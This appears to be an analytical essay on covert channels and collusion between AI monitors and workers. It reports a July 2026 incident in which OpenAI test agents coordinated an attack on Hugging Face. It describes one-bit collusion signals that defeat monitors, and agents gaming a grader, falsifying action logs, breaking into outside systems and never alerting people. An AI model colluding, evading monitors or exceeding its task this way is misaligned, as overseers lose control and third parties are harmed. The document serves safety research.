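*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer doesn't want the service's owner to see it. If the service does its job badly, the wrong answers are evidence of that, but a leak usually leaves the customer no sign.

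The customer can stop the service from writing files for its owner and wipe its memory between uses, but the owner still has to receive a bill. If any amount from $100.00 to $100.99 looks plausible, the service can choose among 100 amounts and so send log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more. He called the bill a legitimate channel and used "covert" for channels that nobody intended for communication, such as slowing the computer down in a pattern the owner could detect. A worker's program is also a legitimate channel, since a monitor can't review it without reading it.

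Lampson's remedy was to let the customer calculate the bill from published rates, so that the service could only accept or refuse the job. Even a refusal could leak one bit if the service decided after reading the data. Where full protection was impractical, he suggested that the customer accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

Capacity is a long-run average, however, so a channel with zero capacity may still leak a short secret. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) gave the example of a channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one tick, the second two, the third four, and so on, so *n* bits take 2^*n* − 1 ticks. The average rate, *n*/(2^*n* − 1), falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. They proposed that security analysts also consider how long the secret is and how accurately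 it has to arrive. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and those that only a fast, continuous leak would.

### Partners who know what matters

Christian Schroeder de Witt, of the University of Oxford, returned to Lampson's customer in June 2026. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, he supposes that the service and its owner are both capable of reasoning about what to send and how to read it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

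1. The customer can't close the channel completely. The billing program may be too complicated to replace, for example, and she can check only that the bill looks about right.
2. The service and its owner know many of the same things about the world, so some facts stand out to both of them as focal points.
3. One of those facts can be stated very briefly and would do the customer great harm, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan.
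4. Both partners know that this is the fact worth sending, so the service needs to send only the answer.
5. A limit on the number of leaked bits therefore doesn't limit the harm.

Suppose the customer's record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts and only one is dangerous. A service that leaked one fact at random would reveal the dangerous one one time in a thousand. If it had to tell the owner which fact it was sending, it would need about ten bits to identify the fact and one more for the answer. If the service and the owner already agree on which fact matters, the service needs to send only the one-bit answer.

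A single bit can also trigger a joint action. Suppose two employees must both approve a large payment, and a fraudulent approval by only one would fail and be noticed. If they share an aim and each knows what the other can do, a signal meaning "now" is enough. The loss depends on the size of the payment, not the length of the signal. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to the game theorist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1974 how a mediator's brief private recommendations can steer players to one of many possible joint outcomes.

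Schroeder de Witt partly accepts the objection that this is just compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, but he worries that the partners choose which information to keep according to the harm it can do. He also acknowledges that researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker. In their models, though, the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker wants to know, whereas strategic partners can make that choice themselves.

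### When a limit on leakage does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The partners don't have enough in common to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

An old-fashioned billing program meets the first condition because nothing in it favors a credit score over any other part of the record. To claim this for a language model, overseers would need evidence that it can't or won't choose its signals for their effect. The second condition is hard to establish for copies because they have the same weights, so the same things stand out to them, at least when their contexts are similar.

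Whether the third condition holds depends on how the harm is spread across the leaked bits. A limit of ten bits a day would delay the theft of a million-bit file by about 274 years if the thief needs the whole file. The same limit gives no protection when the secret is whether one customer has a certain illness. If the illness affects one customer in a hundred, that fact has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so even a limit of one bit per customer is too high.

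The limit also has to apply to the total across all messages about the same secret. A channel that carries at most 0.01 bits per message could still carry up to one bit over a hundred messages. Schroeder de Witt concludes that when so much depends on a single fact, the overseer would have to remove the channel, because reducing it isn't enough.

### A monitor that only passes or flags

A monitor that can only pass or flag a program needs only one bit of information from a colluding worker, indicating whether a flaw came from that worker. If the worker puts a harmful flaw in one program in a thousand, the entropy of that signal is only about 0.01 bits per program, because nearly all programs contain no such flaw.

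Suppose that people play both roles and the experimenter reports that they communicated at only about half a bit per program. They may still collude successfully almost every time, because the monitor only has to judge whether a flaw came from its partner. Judging this correctly nine times out of ten corresponds to a channel capacity of just 0.53 bits per program. At half a bit per program, the same players would need about 200 programs to send a 100-bit message.

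Even much lower rates can be misleading. The table shows two imaginary teams, tested on the worker's flawed programs and on similar ones the overseers wrote.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's flawed programs passed | 60% | 5% |
| Overseers' flawed programs passed | 40% | 0% |
| Channel capacity per program | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |

Team A's monitor misses so many of the overseers' flaws that they would soon stop trusting it. Team B's monitor catches all of the overseers' flaws but lets through one in twenty of the worker's flaws. Both teams have about the same capacity, but Team B is much more dangerous in the long run because its monitor looks perfect and the overseers have no reason to replace it.

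Experimenters should therefore report how often the players communicate the one bit that matters, and how often the monitor makes the same "mistake" on flaws from other sources. A low signalling rate is reassuring only if the success rate on that bit is also low. Even then, the result might not apply to models, since copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably got one bit past a casual inspector in the word game.

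### Posing as a partner

An overseer could test for collusion by posing as the worker. They would write a flawed program, add something that looks like a signal, and see whether the monitor lets the program through. Schroeder de Witt gives two reasons to expect such tests to fail.

One reason is that outsiders generally can't predict or reproduce a learned convention. Ten signals can be paired with ten meanings in 10! (3,628,800) ways, all equally useful if both partners know which one they're using. Which one they learn may depend on accidents such as the starting weights or quirks in the training data. An outsider who can't rerun the training may see that the partners succeed but not know which code they use, let alone be able to write in it.

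So if the monitor flags an overseer's imitation, that may show only that the imitation was bad. Suppose the overseers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a monitor would collude with its copies. A person writes one marked program, and the monitor flags it. If a colluding monitor would have recognised the person's mark only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of collusion falls to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.5), or 49 per cent. If another copy had written the mark and a colluding monitor would have recognised it 80 per cent of the time, the same result would lower the chance to 0.1/0.6, or 17 per cent. (Both calculations assume that an honest monitor would always flag the program.)

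A developer can use a copy because, unlike the outsider Schroeder de Witt describes, it has the model's weights. But the copy has to cooperate with the test, and it may not write the same mark under different instructions. A person who plays the worker opposite a real model is in a much weaker position. The overseers learn something important if the monitor goes along with the person, but very little if it doesn't.

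Schroeder de Witt's other reason is that capable agents may learn to authenticate their messages, as Simmons's prisoners did. An overseer without the proof of identity then can't impersonate a partner. But two copies that have never communicated have no obvious private key to authenticate with, and in the word game a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro could still mislead its partner.

### How far the argument goes

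The strategic confinement argument is theoretical, and Schroeder de Witt reports no experiment of his own. Some of the evidence he cites for shared focal points comes from Aharon and colleagues' matching games. A worker and a monitor would each have to realise that the other was looking for a signal, which the players in those games did not have to do. The employees who approve the payment need a common aim as well as common knowledge. If one of them would rather report the fraud, the signal "now" becomes evidence against the other.

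There is also some tension between the premises, because if a fact is harmful enough to be an obvious choice for both partners, their overseers can probably identify it too. The overseers may not know how the partners will encode the answer, but they can often predict the question. They could then keep that fact from the service or reduce what anyone can do with it. In the monitoring case, they know that the worker wants an undeserved pass, so they can limit the damage that any single pass makes possible. This is close to Schroeder de Witt's recommendation to design systems so that harm stays bounded even when some communication gets through.

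More capable AI could also help overseers interpret messages and find hidden channels. Schroeder de Witt replies that this mostly improves monitoring and capacity reduction, which don't reliably limit harm, while the colluders get better at choosing what to send. That is plausible, but he has no measurements of which side gains more. A test like the steganographic gap, which he helped develop, looks for the effects of a message, and he notes that it helps only if those effects are visible before the harm is done.

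The argument applies to people as well as machines. The spectrum bidders, for example, named only a market and left their rivals to work out the threat. Economists have also tested very short messages in the laboratory, although without an overseer to hide them from. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make matching choices but disagree about which match is better. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let players announce only which action they planned to take, which is one bit when there are two possible actions. These players matched significantly more often than players who could not communicate.

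One bit isn't always enough for people, however. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they both take a risky option, but a player who takes it alone does badly. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found that players in this type of game always reached the best outcome when both could send a message, but not always when only one could. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* puts the success rate with one-way messages at 65 per cent. A worker's mark is also a one-way message. Copies might need less reassurance than strangers, but only if they want the same thing and have reason to believe it.

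People can therefore identify the one bit that matters and use it, so a human game can demonstrate the danger Schroeder de Witt describes. But it can't measure how often two copies of the model would choose the same bit without discussing it first.

### The case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler has long argued that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes the common assumption that very capable systems would inevitably join forces against people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to a worker and a monitor that are copies of one model.

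| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder | Worker and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of a defector | Others can carry on | The attempt fails | The attempt fails, but only one partner could defect |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Same weights, different instructions |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | One program, sent one way |
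| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visibility | Depends on whether the monitor has a log or notes |
| Common knowledge | They know their situation | They lack such knowledge | Same training, separate contexts |

Drexler considers the conditions in the third column practical and often useful for other reasons. A developer who wants good answers might have several different systems propose them and several others look for mistakes. Any one critic could expose a deception, and people would then choose among the proposals. Drexler claims only that developers can build groups of AI systems in which collusion is likely to fail, not that every group is safe.

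Suppose a deception succeeds only if all ten critics stay silent, and each stays silent with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, all ten stay silent with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If the critics are copies that all decide alike, the probability is still 80 per cent. The nine extra copies would add almost no protection, although giving them different instructions could make their decisions somewhat more independent.

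Critics of this view reply that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. They wouldn't need identical goals, since two systems with different goals could both benefit from avoiding shutdown. Each might also predict the other's reasoning well enough to cooperate without an explicit agreement. Drexler answered in an online discussion that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". He is right that nobody has proved collusion inevitable, but the burden of proof arguably falls on whoever wants to rely on his safeguards, and he hasn't proved that they would hold against such systems.

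Another objection is that adding members can make a conspiracy easier. Dictators often keep their inner circle small because a larger one gives a rebel more potential allies. Drexler replied that large human conspiracies suffer from defectors, and that deliberate differences between AI systems can make cooperation among them almost certain to fail. Both may be right, depending on how many conspirators a plot needs. Extra systems protect the overseers only if a single refusal can stop the plot. If three conspirators are enough, and each system would join independently with probability 0.2, the chance of finding at least three is about 6 per cent in a group of five and 79 per cent in a group of twenty.

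The systems may also be less diverse than they look. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment even different models gave the same answer far more often than people did. Drexler's argument depends on systems having different knowledge and aims, and models from two companies may not differ enough.

If Schroeder de Witt is right that a single bit can be enough for partners who know what matters, restricting communication, one of Drexler's safeguards, also protects less. Most of the protection then has to come from differences between the systems, conflicting aims, and gaps in what they know about each other. Different instructions might give copies opposing aims, and empty contexts can keep them from learning about each other's situation, but their weights are the same. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger for a varied group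 of critics than for a monitor checking its own copy's work.

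## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: coordination in plain text

Drexler counts on defection to undermine large conspiracies. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents (model instances that can run commands and use software) cooperated against the company's wishes, and investigators found none that tried to warn a person. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

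Two main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer technical report sets out in full. The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who came from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details from their report. Their understanding of the incident changed as OpenAI gave them more data, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity on their second visit and a little over 90 per cent on their third.

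### From a request for help to an attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July. Some of the tasks probably can't be solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

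Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a short request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

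Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

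On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that posted the first request was running out of its allowance when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance introduced itself. The first agent sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. While active, the newcomer sent roughly 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into specialised jobs.

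The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as asking others to hold off or inviting them to veto a plan, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

These conventions are evidence about what copies share before they communicate. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had started a different one five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. So similar agents facing similar problems came up with the same ideas. But when the second inventor tried to write to another agent's mailbox, it didn't exist, because that agent had not heard of the practice. Other agents adopted mailboxes only after seeing or reading about them.

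The agents shared an aim at first because hundreds of them had impossible tasks and were trying to fool the same grader. Later, they also adopted aims from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They often believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but at least one gave up a large remaining allowance after others urged it to.

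OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. When the company searched its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised their own channels. Serious cases, such as sharing data, became more common during one training run. These observations depend on automated searches. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from training in authorised teamwork. That is plausible, but neither investigation trained a similar model without such teamwork to see whether the habit disappeared.

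### Agents that stayed out

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack. Some of these had stopped running before it began, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. More than 90 per cent of these joined, some perhaps only briefly, so at most about 50 did not.

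A few agents refused explicitly. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and added "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But ethical doubts seldom stopped an agent altogether. Wijk and colleagues quote one that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

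A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some noted that they had no obvious way to do it. Instances of one model do not decide independently, so the agents' silence may be closer to one decision repeated many times than to 1,200 separate decisions.

### Motives in the written reasoning

Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

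| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

The model classified understanding the grader as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30 per cent. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that worries about the grader led many agents to continue. Either way, most of these agents appear to have joined because they expected the attack to help with their tasks. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, though many did help.

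The agents' text is on record, but their motives are inferred from it. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. The same model had taken part in the incident, so this was close to untrusted monitoring. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught one.

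### What a few people in a laboratory could reproduce

A laboratory game with 30 players would probably never have started this way. Suppose one player in 5,000 would think of leaving a note for strangers. A group of 30 would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including such a player, while a group of 20,000 agents would have about a 98 per cent chance. An experimenter could plant the first note, but the game would then measure only how people respond to it, not how likely someone is to write one.

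A laboratory experiment can, however, reproduce what a single agent saw. A volunteer could receive an impossible task and find a message board with hundreds of messages written in advance. The experimenter could then measure how often people join in and whether a message from a stranger overcomes their doubts. This would show how a large group pressures one member, but not what 1,200 members can achieve by pooling their discoveries.

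People could easily match the rate at which the agents produced messages and files, since 70,000 among 1,200 agents is about 58 each over five days. The agents' speed advantage was in the work they did between messages. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Experimenters could give human players more time or simpler problems, but then overseers would also have longer to notice.

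The agents who recruited others paid nothing to do so, because OpenAI had already started the new recruits and a single post could reach all of them. Employing 1,200 people for a 40-hour week at $30 an hour would cost $1.44 million. Running agents also costs money, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis alone. A person who invites a stranger into a fraud also risks betrayal, as the students in Rome did, and each further invitation adds to the risk. The agents seldom seemed to weigh this danger. They began to consider impersonation only on 13 July, after one of them accidentally posed as another. Nineteen agents then published digital keys for signing messages, although at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

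An experimenter can make recruitment easy for human players too, by paying them only if they succeed together and giving them no way to report each other. This setup would resemble the position of the agents, who had no obvious way to send a warning. It would also remove much of what normally protects an organisation against its own staff.

Similarity of disposition is the hardest of the four to reproduce and, in this case, the hardest to measure. Identical weights may explain the participation rate, which was above 90 per cent, but so may other factors. The 533 agents had already spent hours on an unauthorised board, so those most likely to object may have left. They also read each other's arguments and could see that others were taking part. Agents running on a second model joined too, so identical weights were not essential. To separate these influences, researchers would need to isolate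 many instances and ask each one whether it would join, before any had seen what the others did.

The instructions also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell by more than 99 per cent when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in a product. A human game that matched how the agents usually behave in a product would therefore have greatly underestimated how readily the model breaks into outside systems without those instructions and software.

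Similarity between agents can also help overseers. The agents wasted days on a grader check that did not exist, partly because they spread the mistake to one another. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' model had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, which could not be done to human conspirators. Activity fell sharply, though the remaining agents continued on a smaller scale.

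### Messages that anyone could read

The agents wrote to each other in abbreviated English and began their messages with the same two letters, which put the messages at the top of the list. This made them easier to find, which is the opposite of the purpose of steganography. The incident is evidence that many instances will cooperate without permission when they can talk freely. It doesn't show whether they can hide a message in ordinary text, because they had little need to.

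The agents tried to deceive the automated grader by falsifying the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts seem to conflict on how far the tampering reached, but both describe the agents as showing little interest in deceiving people.

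People could have read the messages much earlier. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked suspicious activity to an improvised board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident. The overseers mainly failed to pay attention, so a better test for hidden codes would not have helped them.

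Agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that contained too little context for the investigators to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have shared this context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The similar tasks alone might explain this, without any private understanding between copies. Researchers could test this by giving the same messages and task descriptions to equally able models from other developers and seeing whether they understood less.
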